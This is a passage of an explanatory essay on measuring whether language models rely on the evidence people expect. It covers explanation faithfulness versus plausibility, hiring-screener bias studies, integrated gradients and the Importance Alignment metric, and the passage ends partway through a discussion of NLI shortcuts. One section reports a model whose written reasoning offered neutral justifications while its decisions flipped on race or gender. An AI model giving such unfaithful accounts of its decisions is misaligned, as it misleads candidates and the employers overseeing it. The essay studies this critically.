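# Should language models decide for the reasons people expect? Explanations, trust and oversight in deployment

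## What does it mean for a model to decide as people expect?

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to classify or write text. Employers, hospitals and public offices now use such models in decisions about people. People usually judge a model by its accuracy, or how often it is right, but a model can reach the right answer using evidence that has no bearing on the question. Some researchers therefore propose also testing whether the model relies on the evidence people expect it to use. The degree to which it does so is its alignment with expectations. The idea comes from explainable AI, the field that studies why models produce the outputs they do. The words "explain" and "expect" cause the most trouble in this idea.

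*When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*, in the National Law Review, cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report that about 88% of companies already use some form of AI to screen job candidates. Derek Mobley, an African-American man over 40, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in 2023. He had applied for dozens of jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring tools, and every one had turned him down, sometimes within minutes. Workday answers that the employers make the final decision. Mobley objects to the reasons for his rejections, alleging that the software ranked him lower because of characteristics that the law protects.

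Outsiders cannot easily tell what criteria Workday's tools use, but researchers have measured those of another screening model. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model in use at a large European marketplace for freelancers. They wrote 10,800 synthetic profiles of software developers, covering every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, first name and a few other attributes. They paired each profile with 16 project briefs and had the model rate the chance of a hire on a ten-point scale. Because the attributes varied independently, the average change in score when one attribute changes is the effect of that attribute. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform by 1.2, and having the wrong technical skills by 0.7. A female or Arabic-sounding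 first name had almost no effect on the average score. More surprisingly, asking for less money than the client offered also lowered the score.

Now suppose that a developer with one year of experience asks €300 a day for a €400 project that calls for five years, and gets a low score. An explanation is any account of why the model gave that score. It usually takes one of three forms:

- Marked words: a tool highlights "1 year" and "€300" in the profile.
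- Importance scores: a feature attribution method gives each word a number for its influence on the output. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around a single input and takes the weights from the simple one. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of such methods, warn that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's actual output.
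- Prose: the model or a separate program writes a sentence or two. Gemini's own comment on a cheap candidate was "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience".

A human rationale is the words or reasons a person gives for a label or decision, such as the phrases a recruiter underlines in the same profile. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, most of them from human annotators. In one dataset, annotators had to say why "a white race dog runs around his yard" contradicts a sentence that puts the dog on a track. Some marked words, and one wrote that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Human rationales also depend partly on the instructions. Some datasets ask for the words that "support" the label and others for the words that are "essential" for it, and Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that this difference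 affects what people mark.

### Three comparisons

The screening case now includes the explanation, the human rationale, and what actually happened in the model. Researchers compare these in pairs, and they have long tended to make one comparison but report the result as if they had made another.

Plausibility is how convincing or human-like an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate explanations or by checking how much the explanations overlap with human rationales. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. Alignment with expectations is how well the factors that drove the output match the ones people expect to drive it, and it doesn't depend on the explanation.

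The standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They found that many papers confused the two or did not say which they were testing, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with none. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human evaluators should have no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human evaluators measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct answers from the test, because these similarly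 bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

Each of the three matches can hold while the other two fail.

An explanation can be plausible and nothing else. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs and changed only the signals of the candidate's race or gender. In one scenario Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year, recommended interviews for Black and for female candidates at rates 10 to 11% higher. For 63 CVs the decision flipped with the demographic signal, and in none of them did the model's written reasoning mention race or gender. It offered neutral-sounding justifications, of the kind a recruiter might well accept. Qualifications may have counted towards those decisions, but they were identical in both versions of the CV and so cannot account for the flip. (The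 direction of the bias is no law of nature. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which also used pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, found that it reverses from one generation of models to another and depends on the prompt. The gap between decision and stated grounds is the same problem whichever group gains.)

A faithful explanation can be one that nobody would have given or wanted. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring tool that Amazon built and later dropped. The tool had learned from past hiring data in which men dominated some technical roles, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women". An explanation that highlighted "women" would have been faithful to how the tool worked. No recruiter would have given that reason, but it would have been very useful to Amazon's engineers. *Explaining machine learning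 models for natural language*, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, makes the same point with a weather forecaster that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the system works like that, its designers need to know.

Alignment can also hold when the explanation is neither convincing nor true. The Gemini screener could weigh skills and experience as recruiters expect while a broken highlighting tool marks the commas, and the screening would still be fine. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a more misleading tool, which marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would decide better with this tool because the better-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

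If all three matches were exact, and the human rationale were also what people expect of the model, any two would guarantee the third. An explanation that was both faithful and plausible would then show that the model was aligned, while plausibility alone would show nothing about alignment. In practice, the matches are partial. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to grade faithfulness by degrees. An explanation can therefore be mostly faithful and very plausible but still omit the one factor that tipped the decision.

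### Three senses of "expect"

People can expect something of a model only in the sense that they predict it. A job seeker who has read about Amazon's hiring tool may predict that the next one will also mark women down. If she is right, the model relies on exactly the evidence she expected, but that does not count in its favor.

They can also expect something of a model in the sense that they think it ought to do it. Many recruiters would say that a candidate's first name should not matter. On average Gemini met that standard, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it weighed some shortcomings slightly differently depending on the candidate's group: a missing track record counted against men with Arabic-sounding names a little more than against other candidates, and a lack of experience counted against them a little less. Whether this violates the expectation depends on exactly how one states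 it.

People may also expect a model to use the factors they would use themselves. This sense is the easiest to study, since a researcher can show recruiters the same profiles. Hoffmann and colleagues describe how a researcher could encourage honest ratings by telling recruiters that the profiles are artificial but that the real recommendations they get afterwards will depend on their ratings. The standard is awkward, though, because field experiments have found that employers respond to gender and ethnic origin even when qualifications are equal, and a model that copied employers faithfully would do the same. Hoffmann and colleagues leave open whether models should match human preferences at all.

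The penalty for a low daily rate shows how much the senses can differ. A recruiter might be surprised by the penalty and think it unfair to a developer who is merely short of money, yet still pass over developers with low rates in her own hiring.

People conflate these senses. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that without an explanation, people expect an AI system to decide much as they would themselves, and that they interpret any explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. In a preregistered study that showed participants heat maps of the image regions behind an AI system's classifications, the theory quantitatively matched participants' predictions of the system. If this carries over to text, people predict a language model's decisions largely by projecting their own.

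What people would do is itself uncertain. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models as explainers of human choices, but the psychology it cites applies here too. People may have no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements, and they give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly switched its outcome. So the phrases the recruiter underlined may not be the ones she relied on, and a model that relied on exactly those phrases would match her stated reasons but not necessarily her actual ones.

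### The proposal of 2021

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2021) argue in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* that, as language models play a growing part in people's lives, it matters that what the models do aligns with what people expect of them. A model should give accurate outputs, and give them for reasons that fit human expectations. (They distinguish this from the much broader sense of "alignment", which is fitting an AI system to human values.) They devised a metric and tested it on eight models that perform natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

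Their case rests on three arguments:

- People do not generally expect a model to go by spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on the task, so a model that decides as expected should less often be right for the wrong reasons.
- People who have a correct mental model of an AI system, a working idea of where it succeeds and where it fails, make better decisions with its help.
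- Information about how a model decides raises people's trust in it and in some settings improves their decisions, which is a gain as long as the trust goes to models that deserve it.

These arguments do not all require the same sense of "expect". The argument about wrong reasons requires the sense of what a model ought to do, because a spurious cue is still spurious when people predict that the model will use it. The argument about mental models requires only prediction, so a developer can either change the model or teach users how it behaves. Prasad and colleagues write at one point that human expectations should align with what models do, and at another that developers should optimise models to match expectations, even if this initially lowers accuracy. Trust seems to require both senses, because a person has to know what the model bases its decisions on and also think that basis is good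 enough.

Their data also mix the senses. Annotators wrote sentences to fool a model and, when they succeeded, explained why the correct label was correct and why they thought the model had got it wrong. The first explanation concerns what one ought to go by, while the second is closer to a prediction. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations combine the two and leave separating them to later work.

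### When the model writes the explanation

The models in that study gave labels without reasons. An attribution method provided an account of what the model had used, people wrote rationales, and it was an open question whether the two would agree. Current language models write explanations of their own output, called self-explanations. Reasoning models also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text that comes before the answer.

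*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes self-explanations as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They are almost certain to be convincing, because developers optimise language models for coherent and helpful answers and the models tend to agree with their users. They may not be faithful, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and cannot observe that process from outside. Agreement between a model's stated reasons and a recruiter's rationale used to be of some interest, but with self-explanations we would expect it whether or not the model had relied on those reasons.

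Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. When Karvonen and Marks added a company description to the prompt and had three commercial models answer only yes or no, interview rates differed by 6 to 9% between Black and White candidates. When the models had to reason first, the difference disappeared. It came back once the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Partly for this reason, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in hiring, compares prompts with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence rationale. An employer who audits a screener with explanations on and then runs it with them off may be using a different decision procedure from the one they audited.

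Older tests of faithfulness don't work well for these models. A common one deletes the words that an explanation names as important and checks whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a large model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or change its answer because a comma is missing. An unchanged output is evidence against the explanation, but a changed one is harder to interpret because the damaged text alone may have caused the change. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. A model's account of what it relied on is at best a hypothesis, which somebody still has to test by varying the CVs and comparing the scores.

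## How is the match between a model's reasons and people's expectations measured?

Hoffmann and colleagues could tell what changed Gemini's scores because they had written the freelancer profiles themselves and could change one attribute at a time. Most text isn't divided into separate attributes. To check whether a model responds to an ordinary paragraph as people expect, researchers need one list of numbers for how much each word influenced the model, another for how much people expected it to, and a rule for comparing the two. Prasad and colleagues call their version Importance Alignment.

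### What the model used

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The obvious way to measure a token's influence is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when those numbers change slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that the gradient can miss an input's influence. Their example is a model with a single input, whose output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the only input must be responsible. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the input gets no credit.

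Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of any information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, for example the probability it gives to the label "contradiction". The real input is x, the baseline is x′, and xᵢ is one of the numbers in x. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and multiplying it by the distance between x′ᵢ and xᵢ gives the contribution of xᵢ. In the single-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the contribution is 1, as it should be. A word's score is the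 sum of the contributions of its numbers. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. No word has that embedding, so the model never receives it in normal use. The choice of baseline affects the scores, because they always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Prasad and colleagues do not say which baseline they used.

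They chose integrated gradients because the method satisfies certain axioms. For example, two models that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of could distinguish errors in the attribution method from misbehavior by the model or the effects of altering the input. The method is therefore justified more by mathematics than by tests against known answers. It also needs the model's gradients, which outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial model don't have.

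Prasad and colleagues compute the scores for the correct label. A word's score is positive if the word pushed the model towards that label and negative if it pushed the model away. They then take the absolute value, which keeps only the size of the push.

### What people expected

The expectations come from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), the dataset whose annotators wrote sentences to fool a model and explained each success in prose. It would have been more direct to ask people which words would change the prediction most if someone blanked them out. Prasad and colleagues thought that most non-experts would find this question unnatural. Ideally, they add, one would recruit people who understand integrated gradients and have them predict the scores. Instead they turned the prose into word scores in three ways, which they call oracles because they treat the human explanation as the truth:

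- The hard oracle gives a word 1 if it also appears in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. Very common words such as "the" always get 0.
- The soft oracle is meant to catch synonyms and paraphrases, which the hard oracle misses. It uses a second model of the same design, which receives the text together with an explanation and has to give the NLI label and also say whether the explanation belongs to this text or to another one. The integrated gradients of this second model serve as the expected importances.
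- For the expert oracle, three of the paper's authors read each explanation and marked the words that they believed its writer had considered important. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it.

### From two lists to one score

Suppose a news text reports that two workers escaped from a burning factory, and the hypothesis is "Nobody survived last week's factory fire". The correct label is contradiction, but the model answers "neutral". The annotator explains: "Two workers survived, so nobody is wrong." An explanation drawn at random from another example reads: "The text says that the factory opened last." Looking only at the six words of the hypothesis, the lists might be:

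| | Nobody | survived | last | week's | factory | fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model importance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected, own explanation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected, random explanation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison uses Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. The calculation multiplies each word's distance from the first list's average by its distance from the second list's average, then adds up the products, which here total 0.467. Dividing that total by the product of the two lists' spreads (0.440 × 1.155) gives r = 0.92.

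A high correlation can arise simply because a model always gives weight to words in certain positions, or to words that are frequent in both texts and explanations. Prasad and colleagues control for this by computing the same correlation with the randomly chosen explanation, which here gives r = −0.46.

Correlations bunch up near 1 and −1, which makes them awkward to average. The Fisher transform, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), stretches out the ends of the scale. It turns 0.92 into 1.58 and −0.46 into −0.50. The difference is 2.08, and reversing the transform gives a final score of about 0.97. (In the study itself, they average the differences over all examples before reversing the transform.)

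The final score is higher than the original correlation because the random explanation correlated negatively with the model's importances. If the right explanation had correlated with them at 0.5, the score would have been 0.78. Importance Alignment is the right explanation's correlation minus the random one's, so a score of 0.39 doesn't mean that the model and the annotators correlate at 0.39.

### Eight models

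Six of the models in the study were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each in a "base" and a "large" version. BInferSent is an older, recurrent network. The last model is a bag of words, which ignores word order. Prasad and colleagues trained all of them on the same NLI data and averaged over five random seeds. These are the alignment scores on the 60 examples that the experts annotated, next to accuracy on ANLI, where guessing among the three labels would give 33%:

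| Model | Expert oracle | Hard oracle | Soft oracle | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 48.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 50.5% |
| BInferSent | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 40.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 58.1% |
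| Bag of words | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 35.8% |

The large version of each transformer scored lower than the base version with every oracle. With the expert oracle the base versions averaged 0.34 and the large ones 0.23, and a regression that allowed for differences between examples confirmed the effect of size. Smaller isn't always better, since the bag of words scored close to zero. But BInferSent, which got only 40% of the answers right, scored above all three large transformers with the expert oracle. (Self-explanations seem to go the other way: researchers reported in 2026 that those of larger models overlap more with human rationales. That compares one text with another, though, and leaves open what drove the output.)

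Accuracy and alignment were mostly unrelated. The expert scores correlated with accuracy at 0.42, but only because the bag-of-words model did badly on both. Without it, the correlation was −0.04. For the hard oracle, the correlation was 0.39 when Prasad and colleagues used all the examples a model got wrong instead of the 60. They conclude that accuracy and alignment are complementary ways to evaluate a model. That may be true, but a measure that was mostly noise would also be unrelated to accuracy, so the result can't show that alignment adds anything useful.

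A better test would be whether alignment correlates with other signs that a model decides for good reasons. Prasad and colleagues tried this with HANS, a set of NLI problems designed to catch models that use crude shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a text entails any sentence made up of words from the text. A model that does this will conclude from "the judge thanked the lawyer" that the lawyer thanked the judge. Annotators presumably don't expect such shortcuts, so models with high alignment should do better on HANS. But the correlations were 0.04 with the hard oracle, −0.21 with the soft one and 0.23 with the experts, and none was statistically significant. Splitting HANS by type of shortcut didn't reveal a clear relationship either. Of the 20 correlations that the paper reports, counting the splits and both sets of examples, only one, a negative one, was significant at the 5% level,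 which is about what one would expect by chance.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that HANS and their metric capture different kinds of human-likeness. HANS tests general rules about how a model should not decide, while the annotators explained individual cases. This is possible, but it weakens the argument that models which decide as expected are less often right for the wrong reasons, because HANS was the study's own test of that argument. The null result isn't strong evidence against the argument either. The study had five training runs of each of eight designs, and runs of the same design tend to resemble each other, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

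### Does the score measure what it should?

The HANS comparison might have failed for a more basic reason. ANLI contains explanations only where a model was fooled, so Prasad and colleagues computed alignment only on examples that the model got wrong. Those examples can't show whether a model is right for the wrong reasons, because that requires a correct answer. The invented model above scored 0.97 because it gave most weight to "Nobody" and "survived", as the annotator expected, but it misread those words and got the answer wrong. An employer would also want to know what a screener relied on in the applications it judged correctly.

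Another problem is that the explanations mix why the label is right with why the model was fooled. Suppose the annotator had added, "The model probably saw factory and fire and assumed the worst." The hard oracle's values would become 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the model's correlation would drop from 0.92 to 0.26. The model would lose most of its score for not using evidence that the annotator thought it should not have used. The annotators were also explaining the failure of the particular model they had just fooled, but Prasad and colleagues assume that the explanations apply to other models too.

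This mixture is also the reason for the absolute value. If the annotators had given the two kinds of explanation separately, one could have matched the first with the words that pushed the model towards the correct label and the second with those that pushed it away. Because they did not, the score ignores direction. For a hiring tool this would be a serious gap, because a screener that counted experience against candidates would get the same score as one that counted it in their favour by the same amount. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 19 of whom described the direction of a feature's contribution as critical. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, and would have trusted the model if a bankruptcy counted towards the denial but not if it counted against it.

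The oracles are unreliable. The hard oracle's word scores correlate with the experts' at only 0.24 and the soft oracle's at 0.14, while the two automatic oracles correlate with each other at 0.11. The experts are a better reference, but they were guessing what somebody else had thought, and there are only 60 examples with one explanation each, although several explanations may be equally valid. The soft oracle's quality also depends on the model behind it. Prasad and colleagues write that their explanation-informed models matched or surpassed the accuracy of the originals. That is roughly true of the transformers, but BInferSent and the bag of words reached 21% and 19% on a task with six possible answers, where guessing gives 17%, so their soft scores mean very little.

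Prasad and colleagues defend the metric by pointing out that their conclusions held with all three oracles. This is true of their comparison of base and large transformers, and it is reassuring that such different stand-ins for human expectations gave the same ranking. But all three scores also depend on the integrated gradients of the model under test. If these are noisier for large models, all three scores will fall even if large models rely on exactly the evidence that people expect.

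### Overlap with human rationales

A simpler approach is to have people mark the evidence and count how much of it an explanation recovers. The standard scores for this come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets that range from film reviews to reports of medical trials, all with human rationales. Three scores measure agreement with the rationales:

- Intersection over union divides the number of words in both passages by the number in either. If the human rationale is "Nobody survived" and the explanation marks "Nobody survived last", the result is 2/3. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match and then combine precision (the share of marked passages that match) and recall (the share of human passages found) into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The measure comes from computer vision, where researchers also compare the image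 regions a model used with those that people expected.
- Token F1 does the same word by word, without requiring a match of whole passages. "Nobody survived last" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.8. If the explanation marks "survived last" instead, token F1 is 0.5, but the passage no longer counts as a match at all.
- The area under the precision-recall curve is for explanations that score every word. One marks the highest-scoring word, then the top two, and so on, and computes precision and recall each time. The area is 1 if all the words in the human rationale come before all the others.

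The last of these uses only the order of the scores. In the invented example the area is 1, because "Nobody" and "survived" have the two highest scores. If the scores were nearly equal, at 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.19, 0.11 and 0.10, the area would still be 1, but Pearson's correlation would fall from 0.92 to 0.61. Two reasonable measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a model that spreads its attention widely is deciding as people expect.

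All three scores are calculated as if annotators had marked all the evidence, but often they marked only part of it. Many rationales in ERASER are sufficient to justify the label but not comprehensive. If an annotator stopped after the first negative sentence of a film review, an explanation that also marks the second loses precision even though the evidence is real. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive rationales for parts of some datasets for this reason. Annotation instructions can also distort the scores. In e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis when the label was neutral, so an explanation that points to the premise counts as wrong even if the premise matters. Annotators also disagree with each other. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 depending on the dataset, so a perfect score against one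 person's rationale isn't a sensible target.

Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a related objection for images. An attribution can be checked by measuring how much of it falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But the surroundings sometimes help identify the object, as when a butterfly sits on a leaf. If the model uses the leaf, an attribution that includes it is accurate even though part of it falls outside the box.

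All of these scores measure plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues propose two more to measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls without the marked words, and sufficiency is how much it falls with only those words. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

Their results for film reviews show how far the two kinds of score can come apart. DeYoung and colleagues explained the same classifier, with 97% performance, in three ways and compared the results with random word scores:

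| Explanation of the film-review classifier | Overlap with rationales (area under the curve) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes as the network combines information, overlap most with the words that human annotators mark. LIME hardly beats random scores on overlap, but deleting the words it picks hurts the model's predictions most. On e-SNLI, however, LIME came first on both measures. On a set of short common-sense questions, random scores reached an overlap of 0.59, against 0.61 for attention, presumably because annotators had marked much of each question. Without a random comparison, like the one Prasad and colleagues build into their metric, 0.61 would look like a good score.

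The film-review classifier's score for alignment with people's expectations was 0.42 with one attribution method and 0.28 with another. The model and its decisions were the same in both cases, so the two scores can't both be its real alignment, and they depend partly on the method.

Overlap scores come closer to measuring alignment when one component of a model selects passages and another decides from those passages alone. DeYoung and colleagues also tested systems of this kind. Because the second component sees only the selected passages, a selection that matches the human rationale means the decision was based on the expected evidence. The best of these systems reached a token F1 of 0.81 on a fact-checking dataset but only 0.13 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. However, the selecting component has read the whole text, and why it chose a passage remains unknown.

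### How far attribution methods disagree

Ordinary models have no such separation, so the measurement depends on the attribution method. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, attention, DeepLIFT (which traces differences in the network's activations from a baseline) and two versions of SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among words. They used each method to rank the words in 500 texts from each of five datasets, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

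The average tau between methods, excluding attention, was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. The averages exclude comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, which resemble each other by design. On the NLI dataset SNLI, the tau between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.15. Prasad and colleagues say that any other faithful method could replace integrated gradients, and they leave trying LIME or SHAP to future work. With agreement this low, a different method could change the results considerably.

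Some of the disagreement is harmless. Neely and colleagues point out that a text may have many equally good rankings of its words. If two words together make a contradiction, as "Nobody" and "survived" do, there may be no fact about which is more important, and the order of the unimportant words doesn't matter. They argue that low agreement doesn't show that the methods are wrong, only that they can't be assumed to be interchangeable. Picking the method that agrees most with the others would also be a mistake, because agreement isn't a sign of quality when the correct answers are unknown.

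But the disagreements that users of these tools run into are less trivial. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, who usually look only at the top five to ten features. Of these, 21 had run into methods that disagreed, for instance over which features were at the top, their order or their direction. Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires them to be in the same position. If one method lists "Nobody, survived, last" and another "survived, Nobody, fire", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. On text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that rank agreement fell for every pair of methods as the list of top words grew longer. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations,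 in 86% of responses they either used a rule of thumb, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a screener scores each candidate by the lower of two ratings, one for skills and one for experience, so a candidate with 1 for skills and 3 for experience gets 1. Integrated gradients, with zero as the baseline, gives skills all the credit, because skills remains the lower rating as both rise proportionally from zero. The game-theoretic rule considers both orders in which the ratings could rise. In each order, the rating that rises last gets the credit, so on average each gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function as an example and admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that always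 treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such proofs, but notes that each one fixes the family of methods and the path from the baseline in advance. Palikhe and colleagues remark that it is unclear which baseline SHAP should use for a missing word. A recruiter's rationale can't settle which method or baseline to use, because the recruiter was never asked to compare the candidate with a baseline.

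Even a single method can give unstable results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares ten copies of DistilBERT whose attention weights differed by a little random noise. The copies' rankings of words by attention had an average correlation of only 0.64. For 88% of pairs of neighbouring words, the word that ranked higher changed in more than a tenth of the comparisons. Neighbours such as "very" and "good" carry much of the same information, so small changes determine which ranks higher. The problem is probably milder in practice, because the noise was larger than the changes that fine-tuning makes, and among fine-tuned copies 14.5% of pairs were this unstable.

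This matters for the finding about model size. Comparing models with one method seems safer than trusting any single score, but only if the method works equally well on all of them. The methods agreed much less on the transformer than on the recurrent network, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed up to 1,000 points instead of 300 to approximate the integral for a highly nonlinear translation system. Perhaps large transformers rely less on the evidence that people expect, or perhaps integrated gradients describes them less well. We cannot tell which from the 2021 study.

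### What current toolkits measure

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that automates much of this work. The toolkit runs eight attribution methods on a text classifier and scores the results for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. An explanation counts as simpler if it concentrates its weight on fewer words. The toolkit uses ERASER's three plausibility scores, but its faithfulness scores blur the important words to varying degrees instead of deleting them outright, as ERASER does. It includes datasets of film reviews, hate speech and NLI. Of the other toolkits, Captum offers 22 attribution methods but only two evaluation scores, and Inseq handles models that generate text but has no built-in evaluation scores.

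Dhaini and colleagues tested the methods on a transformer that classifies film reviews. DeepLIFT was the most faithful overall, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP agreed most with the human rationales. They advise users to choose a method by the property they care about most.

That advice can badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a model decides as people expect. They might well pick SHAP for its plausibility and then report its overlap with human rationales as evidence about the model. But a method chosen for giving human-looking answers might give them even when the model relied on something else. It makes more sense to choose a method for its faithfulness and then compare its results with the human rationales, even if the overlap turns out lower.

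The toolkit also covers only classification, where there is one output to explain. When a model writes text, each word of the output needs its own attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for the translation system and found that the German "Morgen" depended mostly on the English "morning", as a translator would expect. For a paragraph of medical advice, it is much less clear which words of the patient's question each word of the answer should depend on, so the list of human expectations would be harder to obtain than the attributions.

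## Does relying on the expected evidence make a model fail less on new cases?

The argument of Prasad and colleagues about wrong reasons concerns failures that nobody has seen yet. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Training data contain spurious correlations.
2. Training rewards a model for right answers however it reaches them, so a model easily picks these patterns up.
3. Developers usually test a model on data from the same source, where the same patterns hold. High accuracy there doesn't show whether the model depends on them.
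4. When the model meets cases where a pattern no longer holds, it fails.
5. People don't expect a model to use such patterns. A mismatch between the evidence it uses and the evidence they expect is therefore a warning that comes before the failure.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give a medical example. Researchers had trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would return to hospital, so that the riskiest cases could get priority. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had done well in the training data because hospitals had given them better care from the start. Test data from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, but a doctor who saw what the model did with asthma would have objected at once. (Importance Alignment, which ignores direction, might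 have missed the problem, since doctors do expect asthma to matter.)

A model can score higher than people on a benchmark and still rely on shortcuts. By 2023 the best systems had beaten the human baselines on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why the comparison was unfair. One is that systems can find and exploit spurious correlations between training and test items, while people cannot.

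### Shortcuts in natural language inference

Researchers first documented this problem thoroughly for language models in natural language inference (NLI). Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the standard training sets, SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018), and models soon scored well on both. In 2018 two groups found that a model could do far better than chance when given only the hypothesis. This should be impossible, since the label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the other text, the premise. The models were using annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the way annotators wrote their sentences. For example, "not" often appears in pairs labeled "contradiction", so a model can do well by answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

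McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models also used shortcuts based on sentence structure. They built HANS to test for three:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made up of its words, as in the example of the judge and the lawyer.
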